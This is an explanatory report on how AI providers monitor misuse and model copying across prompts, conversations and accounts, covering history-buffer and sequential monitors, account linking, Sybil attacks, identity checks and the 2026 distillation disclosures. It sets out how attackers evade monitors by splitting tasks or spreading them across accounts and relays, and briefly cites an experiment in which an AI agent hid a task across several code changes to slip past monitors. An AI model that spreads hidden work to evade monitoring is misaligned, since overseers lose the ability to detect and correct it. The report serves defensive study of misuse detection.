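A rough calculation shows why the buffer helps even though its guard model is mediocre. If a user has sent 400 prompts, four of them harmful, the last 30 would contain 0.3 harmful prompts on average. The guard model that the researchers trained on examples of the attack had an AUC of 0.76. If its scores for harmful and innocent prompts follow bell curves of equal width, about a third of the harmful prompts would rank in the top 30. The second model would then usually see one or two harmful prompts among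 the 30.

The benefit depended on which model read the buffer. AUC rose from 0.76 for single prompts to only 0.79 for users with the trained guard model, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model.

The researchers also measured precision, the share of flags that are correct, at thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful cases (90% recall). When one prompt in ten was harmful, precision was 15.6% for the single-prompt check and 18.7% for the buffer. When one in 100 was harmful, precision was 1.5% for the single-prompt check and 13.0% for the buffer. Raising recall to 99% barely changed the buffer's precision, which was 18.7% and 11.9%, respectively.

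More than four in five of the buffer's flags were wrong. The paper calls this a false-positive rate, but the figure equals one minus the precision in every row, so it doesn't give the share of innocent users who were flagged. Calculating that share would also require knowing how many of the simulated users were attackers.

The comparison probably also overstates the buffer's advantage, because the buffer's precision is measured over users while the single-prompt check's appears to be measured over prompts. If one prompt in 100 is harmful but a much larger share of users are, a monitor that flags users will have higher precision even if it is no better at distinguishing harmful from harmless. AUC doesn't depend on those proportions, so its rise from 0.71 to 0.86 is better evidence that the history helps. Even so, Brown and colleagues found that attackers who adapted to the buffer could greatly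 increase the number of false alarms for every classifier tested.

### Reading a task as it unfolds

A sequential monitor reads a conversation from the beginning and updates its assessment after each message. It can therefore detect that several harmless steps are leading toward a harmful result, possibly in time to stop the last one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* compares such monitors on decomposed tasks from DecomposedHarm, which Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues published in 2025 along with their own sequential monitors.

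The benchmark uses 582 harmful and 583 harmless task sequences, and the harmful ones have a median of seven requests. Gemma 4, a freely available model from Google, served as the agent carrying out the requests and also simulated the output of the agent's software tools. In a harder version, the researchers inserted harmless requests between the harmful ones, with a 50% chance at each gap. Each monitor scored suspicion from 1 to 10, and the researchers chose thresholds that flagged at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

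They also measured when the first flag came. For each harmful conversation they marked a harm window, which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the final goal. The table shows the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor:

| What the monitor reads and judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78.4% | 33.4% |
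| The whole conversation, judging the overall intent | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Suspicious quotes that another model call extracts from the conversation | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Giving the monitor the conversation's history raised the detection rate from 78.4% to about 95%. Two of Chen and colleagues' own prompts did about as well, at 94.4% and 94.9%. Even without the history, the monitor did far better than the guard model in Brown and colleagues' experiment, which ranked pieces of biology questions only slightly better than chance. Much of the difference is probably due to the tasks, since a biology question can look entirely innocent, while an agent may have to take an openly harmful step to finish its task. In one of the benchmark's conversations, the agent sends a phishing email, collects the passwords that come back and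 mails the stolen data to the attacker.

The timing results look poor mainly because the monitors raised flags too early, often during preparatory steps that didn't directly cause harm. An early flag on a harmful conversation may be a success for a provider trying to stop an attacker from finishing a task. Early flags are a problem if honest users take the same preparatory steps, but the 10% limit on flagging harmless conversations already accounts for this. The researchers also chose the timing thresholds using the same conversations they used for scoring. Setting the thresholds on separate data lowered the share of first flags inside the window by about 12 percentage points on average.

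Monitors also had trouble with refusals. The researchers copied harmful conversations and edited each copy so that the agent refused at the point where it had first committed to something harmful in the original. Most of the models they tried as monitors still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies, even when told to judge only the agent's actions. The benchmark counts those flags as errors because no harm followed. A provider that watches accounts might not consider them errors, since the user did make the harmful request and could try again.

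A 10% false-alarm limit is high for a live service. Gemma 4 also wrote every agent message and tool output, so real conversations may be harder to classify. Each history is a single conversation, so these results don't cover an attacker who spreads the pieces over several sessions, even within the same account.

Showing a monitor more history isn't always enough. The benchmark's researchers cite an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden task across several proposed changes to a software project. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, while one that tracked how suspicion built up over time caught it. This supports the design of Brown and colleagues' buffer, which keeps old evidence even after hundreds of newer prompts.

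### When one account doesn't hold one person's history

A per-account monitor works as intended only if the account contains the copier's or attacker's whole history and nobody else's. PRADA tracks the distances between queries separately for each client. Pal and colleagues define a user as a single account belonging to one individual, and Brown and colleagues assume a stable identifier that connects a user's sessions.

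As long as that assumption holds, the case for monitoring is strongest when a service has a narrow purpose and the copier sends many queries. PRADA and VarDetect caught most or all of the copying methods in their tests, though the right threshold varied from one service to another. The conversation-level results for decomposition are encouraging, but a provider that used the buffer to block users automatically would mostly block innocent ones. The buffer's flags are better suited to choosing which accounts to examine more closely.

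The assumption can fail when several people share an account. A business may give all its employees one login, or build an app that sends thousands of customers' requests through a single account. A copier's queries then make up only a small part of the history. With the strict threshold of 0.25, VarDetect generally caught copying that made up 15% of an account's queries, but on the clothing classifier it missed copying that made up 5%. The language-model detector also became less reliable at 5%, flagging 59% of windows. Blocking a shared account would also cut off people who had no part in the copying.

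Monitoring a single account can also fail when one person uses several. Per-account monitors caught at most 1% of the copying campaigns that Khilar spread across fifty accounts. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a copier with enough clients could get past PRADA. Brown and colleagues respond that extra accounts require effort and money, especially if each needs its own payment method or identity check, and that switching between them can look unusual. They suggest that providers make disposable identities harder to obtain so that a user's history stays in one place.

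## Linking accounts and sessions to one identity

A provider can infer which accounts belong to the same customer from what they have in common, such as a payment card, a device or the wording of their prompts. It can also verify customers by asking for a phone number, an identity document or proof that a company exists. Inference works on accounts that are already open and requires nothing from honest customers, while verification makes each extra account harder to obtain. Sessions are easier to link than accounts because all the sessions under one login carry the same account name. When people use a service without logging in, the provider has little more than device and network information to link their sessions.

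Linking only some of a copier's accounts can still help. A single account in Khilar's simulated campaigns would take about 45 weeks to fill one window of Liu and colleagues' detector. If the provider linked ten of those accounts, their pooled queries would fill a window in about four and a half weeks, and linking all fifty would shorten that to less than a week.

Partial linking is less effective against decomposition. Suppose an attacker splits a task into four pieces and sends each from a different account, and the provider has a 70% chance of linking each of the other three accounts to the first. If those chances are independent, the provider sees all four pieces together only 34% of the time (0.7³).

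### Inferring a connection from shared traces

Anthropic attributed the copying campaigns it disclosed in February 2026 to particular laboratories using IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections), request metadata (technical details sent with a prompt) and signs of shared infrastructure. In one campaign, it also noticed shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Any of these signals can match for innocent reasons or differ between accounts with the same owner.

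| Signal | What a match establishes | Whom it can wrongly merge | Whom it can wrongly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment method | The same source of money pays for both accounts | Families, or employees with a company card | Someone with several cards |
| Device or browser | The accounts probably ran on the same machine, or on machines with the same settings | Users of library computers, or staff with identical laptops | Someone with a phone and two computers |
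| IP address | The requests came through the same connection | Offices, universities and households | Someone who moves between home, work and a mobile network |
| Timing | The accounts may follow the same schedule or program | Colleagues with the same hours, or businesses that run jobs at midnight | A team that works in shifts |
| Repeated prompt text | The requests may come from the same template or software | Customers of one app, or people who copied a published prompt | One company with several unrelated projects |

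The value of a match depends on how rare it is among strangers. Bayes' rule gives the odds that two accounts have the same owner:

odds after the match = odds before the match × P(match | same owner) / P(match | different owners)

Suppose one party controls 50 of a service's million accounts. For any of those 50, the odds that another account chosen at random has the same owner are about 1 to 20,000. If half of all pairs with the same owner share a payment card, but only one in a million unrelated pairs does, a shared card multiplies the odds by 500,000, to about 25 to 1. If the two accounts instead share a university's network used by one in 100 of the service's accounts, the odds rise only fiftyfold, to about 1 to 400, even if half the pairs with the same owner would match there too.

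A provider can multiply the ratios for several signals only if the signals are independent, and often they aren't. Five colleagues at a small company may share a card, an office connection, working hours and a prompt template. All four signals then match simply because the colleagues work together. Matching signals are therefore better evidence that accounts are coordinated than that their owners are doing anything wrong.

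Merging those five colleagues is still correct if they are collecting answers for one training set, because the company is then the coalition and the total should cover all of them. Merging them is a mistake only if their work is unrelated.

Mistakes can also spread along chains of matches. A simple program might group two accounts whenever they share a signal, then add every account that matches a member. If Ana shares a card with her brother Ben, and Ben uses the same university network as Chloe, Ana and Chloe end up in one group even though their accounts share no signal. Thousands of other students on that network could end up in the group the same way. A provider can avoid this by ignoring common signals or requiring a rare one for each link, but it will then miss more of the accounts that belong together.

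Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a policy of tracing suspicious accounts to an organization instead of banning them one at a time. The company says it is highly confident that it has identified the right organizations, but it does not report how often it links accounts wrongly. It also reports that the operators of one large campaign disguised their network, email and payment details, which this kind of tracing depends on.

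### Why one party can appear as many

Some accounts with the same owner will share no visible trace. Douceur proved in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that there is no general way to tell whether different identities belong to the same owner without an authority to vouch for them. He studied peer-to-peer networks, in which computers do work for one another without a central operator. Such a network might store copies of a file on several computers so that no single computer can destroy it. This protection fails if one machine has joined under several names and holds every copy. Douceur called the forging of multiple identities a Sybil attack.

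In Douceur's model, a computer has three ways to check whether two names belong to different machines. It can trust an authority, test the names itself, or accept names that others vouch for. Douceur then showed what goes wrong without the authority.

A test has to demand something that one machine couldn't do twice at once, such as solving a separate puzzle for each name within a time limit. But the weakest honest machine must also be able to pass. If an attacker has ρ times the resources of that machine, it can pass as

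g = ⌊ρ⌋

identities, where the brackets mean rounding down. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest member can appear as 1,000 members. The network must also test every name at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can pass the test, free up its machine and start again under another name, with no limit on the total.

Vouching doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the network admits anyone whom q existing identities vouch for. An attacker that gets q identities accepted can use them to vouch for an unlimited number of others. Even an attacker with no more resources than the weakest member can exploit poor coordination. If |C| honest members run their tests at different times, the attacker can present a different name to each set of q members and gain

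g = ⌊|C| / q⌋

identities. With 100 honest members and five required vouchers, that is 20.

These limits disappear only if all participants have nearly equal resources and test every identity at the same time, which Douceur considered unrealistic in a large network. An AI company is in a better position than a computer in Douceur's model because it decides who gets an account. But it doesn't know its customers personally, so it relies on phone companies, banks and governments to vouch for them.

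Douceur warned that identity checks relying on an outside system can weaken when that system changes for unrelated reasons. One storage network of the time derived identities partly from IP addresses, and he noted that a privacy feature proposed for the next version of the Internet Protocol would undermine this method. AI companies that check identity by phone number face a similar risk, because the check weakens if numbers become easier to obtain.

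An authority that issues identities must ensure that each person gets exactly one, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offered no method for doing this. In practice it takes a manual or in-person process, which may be expensive. The authority must also discover and revoke lost or stolen identities.

### The price of an identity

Where a provider can't rule out multiple identities, it can still make them expensive. If a campaign needs N requests and sends q through each identity before abandoning it or losing it to a ban, it needs N/q identities. At a price of c each, the total is

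cost = c × N / q

Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges in its February disclosure, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. If each identity cost $5, the 24,000 would cost $120,000, adding 0.75 cents to the price of each exchange. At $50 each, they would cost $1.2 million, adding 7.5 cents. Both identity prices are assumptions, and the real one depends on what the provider checks and on whether the attacker buys, forges or steals the identities.

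Under the formula, a provider can raise the cost either by demanding something harder to obtain, which increases c, or by reducing q. Banning accounts after half as many exchanges would double the number of identities the campaign needs, to 48,000. Lower usage limits would have the same effect but would also restrict honest customers. A provider that lets several accounts share one proof of identity reduces c. If one phone number can open three accounts, 24,000 accounts need only 8,000 numbers, and a $5 number adds $1.67 to the price of each account.

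Putting a price on each identity is a reasonable defense against industrial-scale copying, because a large campaign needs thousands of identities while an honest customer usually needs only one. It is much weaker against smaller operations. At the higher price, the fifty accounts in one of Khilar's simulated campaigns would cost $2,500. An attacker who splits a refused task into six parts and sends each through a separate identity would pay $300, which is unlikely to deter anyone planning a serious cyberattack.

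### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask customers to prove

The cheapest common check is a code texted to a phone number, which shows that someone had access to the number when the account opened. According to Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, every new Claude user must receive a code on a number from a supported location. The company refuses landlines and numbers from internet calling services, and it allows each number to verify at most three accounts. OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* gives the same limit for the check that comes with a developer's first API key, a secret code that software sends with each request to identify its account.

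Phone checks can link strangers to one identity, because phone companies reissue old numbers. OpenAI's *Phone only signups* warns that customers may see an error about too many sign-ups because someone else previously had their number. The checks can also count one person's work and private accounts against the same limit. On OpenAI's forum, clairebear1 complained in *Why do we need phone number verification for enterprise codex accounts?* of being locked out of a start-up's coding account. The company didn't provide work phones, and the employee's personal number had reached its limit. A reply explained that Business customers have to pass the phone check and Enterprise customers don't. Phone checks can also fail to link one person's accounts, because someone with separate work and personal numbers looks like two people.

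A payment card connects an account to a customer whom a bank has probably identified, but the AI company doesn't normally see the bank's records. Matching accounts by card treats a couple who share a card as one customer, and can treat a person with three cards as three. If a card is stolen, it links the account to the cardholder instead of the person using it.

A government-issued document with a live selfie is stronger evidence of identity because it distinguishes between relatives or colleagues who share a phone, card or network. It reveals a second account only if the provider compares new documents with those it has already accepted, and someone who has changed names or holds two passports may still appear as two people. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun requiring such documents from organizations that wanted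 its advanced models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* (2026 version) allows each person to verify only one account or organization. That rule makes it harder to use one passport for many accounts, but it could inconvenience a freelance developer who works for several clients.

OpenAI may ask a business for its legal name, address, registration or tax number, and official documents, and may check them against public records. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists similar details, plus an identity document from the applicant. These checks establish that the business exists and that a real person has applied on its behalf. They also place all its employees and customers under one identity. However, two subsidiaries of the same parent will look like separate businesses unless the provider traces who owns them.

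Anthropic doesn't sell to customers in China, among other places. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those regions, wherever the companies operate. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies were setting up more subsidiaries in Singapore to get around controls on American technology. OpenAI also has a list of supported countries and accepts identity documents only from those countries.

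OpenAI and Anthropic treat customers who fail verification differently. OpenAI lets customers who don't pass its organization check keep the access they already have, so the check protects only the products and models that require it. It may separately ask individual users for identification, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* allows no exceptions. Anthropic can demand verification when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Inferring whom to verify from these signs spares most honest customers the inconvenience, but it also means that Anthropic doesn't learn who opened an account until the account attracts suspicion. Anthropic has tightened verification in advance for education, security research and start-up accounts, which it describes as the routes that fraudsters exploit most often.

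For the most sensitive capabilities, proof of identity may not be enough. OpenAI tells customers that some models and programs require a separate review, and that approval for one doesn't necessarily cover another. Anthropic argues that companies can offer the most advanced biological capabilities safely only through trusted-user programs, which admit people after checking who they are and where they work. It bases this on cases in which researchers used Claude to redesign toxins. The same work can lead to a painkiller or a weapon, and the company's classifier let most of it through by design, because nobody can reliably tell the purpose from the request. A provider that knows the researcher's institution has some evidence about the purpose.

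### A verified customer may not be the end user

Verification identifies whoever opened an account, but someone else may be sending the requests. Stolen API keys are the simplest case. Anthropic describes an attacker it suspects of ties to the extortion group ShinyHunters. The attacker used a key stolen from one victim for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The provider would have logged those requests under the victim's account, along with the victim's own, so a better identity check when the account was opened would not have helped.

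Resellers create the opposite problem, with many people behind an account that looks like one customer. Anthropic found an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. One of those customers spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A monitor that totalled the account's history would have mixed that hour with the other customers' requests.

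In a relay, the person who writes a request may not be the one who benefits from the answer. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own model's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Those customers had done nothing suspicious and didn't know they were using Claude. Even if Anthropic had known who wrote every prompt, it wouldn't have known that Moonshot was collecting the answers.

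Cloud platforms put another company between a model's developer and its users. A business can buy access to Claude through a cloud company that already has its contract and payment details. Anthropic found that relays spread their traffic across both its own service and third-party clouds. Linking the accounts in such a network may require records from both Anthropic and the cloud companies.

An honest business, such as the maker of a tutoring app, may send all its customers' requests through one API key. The AI provider could ask the business to label each customer's requests with a pseudonym, and could then keep a separate total for each pseudonym. This would help if one of the app's users were abusive, but a dishonest reseller could evade it by attaching a new pseudonym to every request.

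### Know-your-customer duties

Know-your-customer laws require banks to identify their customers. A bank checks a customer's identity when the account opens, rates the risk, watches for unusual activity and later updates its information. EU rules that take effect in July 2027 will require banks to update this information at least once a year for higher-risk customers and every five years for everyone else (Halkina, 2026, *Know your customer without asking too much*). Similar rules for AI would require every provider they covered to verify its customers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers renting computing power.

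The main argument for legally requiring all providers to check identities is that attackers can otherwise move to whichever provider checks least. Anthropic reports that employees of Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, gave up on Anthropic's better-protected Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, expressly because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. That case concerned safeguards on the models, but a copier could seek out lax identity checks in the same way. A legal duty would also keep strict providers from losing customers to rivals that don't ask for a passport. Banning a verified person should also stay effective for longer than banning an email address.

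Banks' experience suggests that the duty would be costly and that some false identities would still get through. Banks typically assign 10–15% of their staff to know-your-customer and anti-money-laundering work, according to research cited by McKinsey and reported in CafeF's *McKinsey*. Halkina notes that British regulators fined the online bank Monzo £21.1 million in 2025 and that people had opened accounts there using Buckingham Palace as their home address. AI companies would also have to collect documents that criminals want to steal.

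Some honest customers would lose access. *Organization verification "Identity rejected" after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a developer who completed every step and was still rejected, with no chance to retry. One complaint doesn't show how common such errors are, but OpenAI doesn't allow manual overrides, so a mistaken rejection can be hard to correct.

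A duty to identify direct customers would also not solve the reseller problem unless it required those customers to identify their own users. Shell companies are another gap, because they could have genuine registration papers. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax, one of the laboratories in its February disclosure, ran a relay through a company with no obvious connection to MiniMax.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) argues that private controls amount to triage. Relay networks replaced banned accounts within hours, and the laboratories behind them faced almost no consequences. The article recommends export restrictions and then sanctions, including on the people who operate the relays. These measures would penalize the laboratories and relay operators, which no sign-up check can do. But the government would need evidence tying the accounts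 to a particular company, and China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Sanctions also face a version of Douceur's problem. The article cites findings that Chinese technology companies already under US restrictions created new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

### Sharing indicators between laboratories

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, lets AI companies compare what they find on their separate services. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the subjects as flaws in models, capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and threats, which may include the names of suspected attackers and technical indicators of an attack. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing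 people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the forum to detect copying that breaks their terms of service.

Sharing findings among providers is useful because the same networks serve several attackers and reach several providers. Anthropic found that some accounts it had traced to the Chinese technology company Alibaba also carried requests from two other companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. When one provider identifies such a network, the others can search their own records for the same servers or payment details. Shared findings can also correct mistakes or confirm attributions. Anthropic corroborated some of its February attributions with reports from industry partners who had seen the same actors. The companies can exchange technical indicators without sharing the text of anyone's conversations.

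Sharing indicators between providers can also spread mistaken links. If one provider wrongly flags a university's network and three others act on the warning, students could lose access to all four services. The providers' agreement would look like independent confirmation, even though they all relied on the same report. To avoid this, a provider could treat a shared indicator as a reason to examine its own evidence. Providers could also set expiry dates on shared indicators, since IP addresses and phone numbers pass to new users.

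Rivals that exchange information about customers may also face questions under privacy and competition law. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, calls the April effort a strong first step but argues that further sharing will require more explicit government oversight. Oversight could give companies clearer rules about what they may exchange, but it could also give governments more say in which customers count as threats. People who lose access would therefore need a way to find out why and to challenge the decision.

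## What the campaigns disclosed in 2026 show about linking

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and US government agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models through networks of thousands of accounts. Their disclosures are the best public record of how providers link accounts in practice, but they are allegations by parties with an interest in the outcome. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

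### The allegations

In February, Anthropic alleged that three laboratories had held over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* reports that, in a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of holding 28.8 million conversations through 25,000 fake accounts between April 22 and June 5.

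By September, Anthropic had raised its count for Alibaba to over 151 million exchanges between May and July, and had accused seven laboratories in all. It also alleged that Moonshot had used 5,380 accounts to relay almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days.

OpenAI and Google described smaller campaigns to extract a model's reasoning, the steps it works through before answering. Providers hide this reasoning partly because it is valuable training data. In February, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model, according to TechInformed. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt from July. At its height, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests in two days, Tom's Hardware reported in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI attributed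 the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. All six except StepFun, another Chinese developer, also appear in Anthropic's September report. WaterISAC's notice of the advisory (2026) lists it as AA26-251A, dated September 8.

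### Requests per account

Dividing the number of requests by the number of accounts gives a rough idea of how conspicuous each account was.

| Alleged campaign | Requests | Accounts | Period | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, February disclosure | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | Not stated | 670 | Unknown |
| Alibaba, June letter | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 days | 1,150 | 26 |
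| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | 850 | 850 |
| Zhipu, extraction of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 2,800 | 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot relay | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 56 | 6 |
| OpenAI's July case, busiest days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 2 days | 4 | 2 |

The daily averages are accurate only if every account stayed active for the whole period. If each account in the Moonshot relay lasted only one day, it sent about 56 requests that day. The average in the Zhipu row is accurate only if the 273 accounts also carried all the exchanges.

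The number of exchanges per account varied widely around the February average. According to Anthropic, Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. Even 1,000 accounts would have averaged 3,400 exchanges each, five times the average for the three laboratories together.

An average for the whole Alibaba campaign would be even less reliable because the accounts changed over time. Anthropic describes a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second pool of unstated size. Dividing the 151 million exchanges by 5,000 accounts gives about 30,000 per account, but using the 25,000 accounts in the June letter gives about 6,000. The busiest day is a better guide to what a monitor could have seen.

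On that day, the average Alibaba account sent almost seven times as many requests as the heavy ordinary user simulated in *Inference-Layer Security*, so a provider could notice it by watching each account separately. At that rate, an account would fill one of Liu and colleagues' 1,500-query windows in less than two days. Alibaba's requests also allegedly contained the same prompt, which would make them easier to recognize. The Zhipu accounts sent about twice as many requests as the simulated heavy user, so they too might have stood out individually. But some honest businesses send this many requests, so volume alone would justify a closer look rather than an automatic ban.

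To catch busy accounts like these, NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with unusually high use. The agencies say Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which could produce both signs.

Those checks would probably have missed the Moonshot relay. Each account's six requests a day come to about 40 a week, close to the 33 per account in Khilar's simulated campaigns, where per-account monitors caught at most 1%. The relayed requests came from Moonshot's customers, so their content could look like ordinary use. A provider would have had to link the accounts to see that together they were sending about 30,000 requests a day.

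The users in OpenAI's case sent even fewer requests each, but those requests followed a recognizable extraction pattern. A stateless check trained on that pattern could flag a single request without knowing anything else about the user. The campaign is only partly an example of piecemeal extraction, because many of its requests were for something OpenAI would refuse to release even once. Linking still helped find the rest of the network. A later investigation found a related group of more than 15,000 users, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). That is almost four times the number who sent the suspicious requests during the two busiest days.

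### How investigators connected the accounts

Investigators have to link accounts to one another and then work out who controls them, and the two steps can require different evidence. In one of its February cases, Anthropic noticed identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across the alleged DeepSeek accounts. This evidence suggested that one operator was spreading work across the accounts, but it didn't identify the operator. Anthropic says it then used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

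Moonshot's accounts were harder to recognize as a group because they were of several types and reached Claude by different routes. Anthropic says request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A sudden switch by many accounts could help a provider link them, although plenty of honest customers also try a new model on its first day.

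A single blocked request can also lead investigators to a network. In May, Anthropic's biological safety classifier stopped someone from using Claude to write a grant application for research that would alter the chikungunya virus's ability to spread and evade immunity. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated further and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The classifier blocked the request without using any history, but it couldn't have shown how many people were using the platform.

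Linking is less useful when the copier obtains answers without sending the requests itself. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Linking the accounts behind those conversations might have led to the vendors or their suppliers, but not necessarily to SenseTime. SenseTime also allegedly used Claude to write its distillation software, which may have helped Anthropic identify the company.

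The disclosures contain less information about how long campaigns ran before anyone noticed. Anthropic gives no start dates for the three campaigns it disclosed in February. Its September report gives the periods over which Anthropic counted exchanges, such as 14 days for DeepSeek and 20 for Xiaomi, but the campaigns may have lasted longer. Together, the June and September figures for Alibaba cover more than three months.

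OpenAI's case has a clearer timeline. Infobae reports that the activity began at low volume on July 1, surged on July 24 and 25, and ended on July 28. The network was active for more than three weeks before the surge, and OpenAI shut it down within four days of the surge's start.

### After the bans

When Anthropic banned the first pool of Alibaba accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. Replacing the first pool would have cost little for a campaign of this size. At an assumed $50 each, 5,000 new identities would cost $250,000, or less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 151 million exchanges.

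Most of the alleged copying by Alibaba seems to have happened after Anthropic identified the campaign. The count in the June letter was 28.8 million conversations up to June 5. If conversations in that count are the same unit as exchanges in the September count, about 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came after June 5. That number could be smaller if Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

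The relay networks that Anthropic described in February also replaced banned accounts. According to Just Security, they did so within hours, though Anthropic's post doesn't give a time. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

The biology platform also recovered. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts after its investigation in May and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep customers' prompts and answers.

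A monitor's running total also restarts when a banned user returns under a new identity, unless the provider links the new account to the old one. Under zero data retention, the provider may have no earlier requests to add up, even if it recognizes the customer.

Besides issuing bans, OpenAI responded to the July campaign by tightening sign-up checks, expanding its monitoring of linked networks and closing a route users could take to recover hidden reasoning, according to Infobae. OpenAI also announced that, from November 20, services giving other people direct access to its models would need prior authorization. Apps that use a model for their own features are exempt. The rule should help OpenAI distinguish declared intermediaries from single customers, but operators of covert relays are unlikely to apply for authorization.

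On November 20, OpenAI published *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the company was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. OpenAI removes whole networks of accounts at once, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Continuing to find so many accounts would be hard unless the operators were opening new ones.

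Companies can also make each account less useful to copiers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The test was internal and covered only hidden reasoning. Copiers could still collect the final answers.

Anthropic also said, according to IBTimes UK, that early evidence suggested new safeguards had cut the data copiers harvested by 90% to 99%. It said it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. If it does ban accounts that quickly, it has become much faster at finding at least some campaigns. But Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, so part of the apparent fall in harvested data could be due to copiers hiding better.

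Copiers may also have moved to other providers. DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, according to a report by the technology news outlet *The Information*, relayed by IBTimes UK. Sources said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the two companies toward OpenAI. In December, *The Information* reported that Chinese developers were targeting Google's newest Gemini models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026). Google was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures.

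The October and December reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and AIAIAI.FYI labels its story a rumor. Still, the pattern would make sense if one company's defenses improved before its competitors' did. NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies already use software that switches to another route when a provider blocks them. The agencies want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare activity, since each may see only part of a campaign.

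### How reliable the disclosures are

The disclosures cover only campaigns that someone detected, so they can't show what share of copying campaigns providers find. Anthropic identified Moonshot partly because request metadata matched the public profiles of Moonshot employees, and a more careful operator might not have left that trace. The disclosures also can't show how often providers wrongly link innocent customers, because the companies publish the networks they are confident about rather than their mistakes.

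The growth in attributed exchanges is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February, then 12.1 million during 14 days in July. DeepSeek may have copied much more after the first disclosure, and Anthropic may also have become better at recognizing DeepSeek's accounts.

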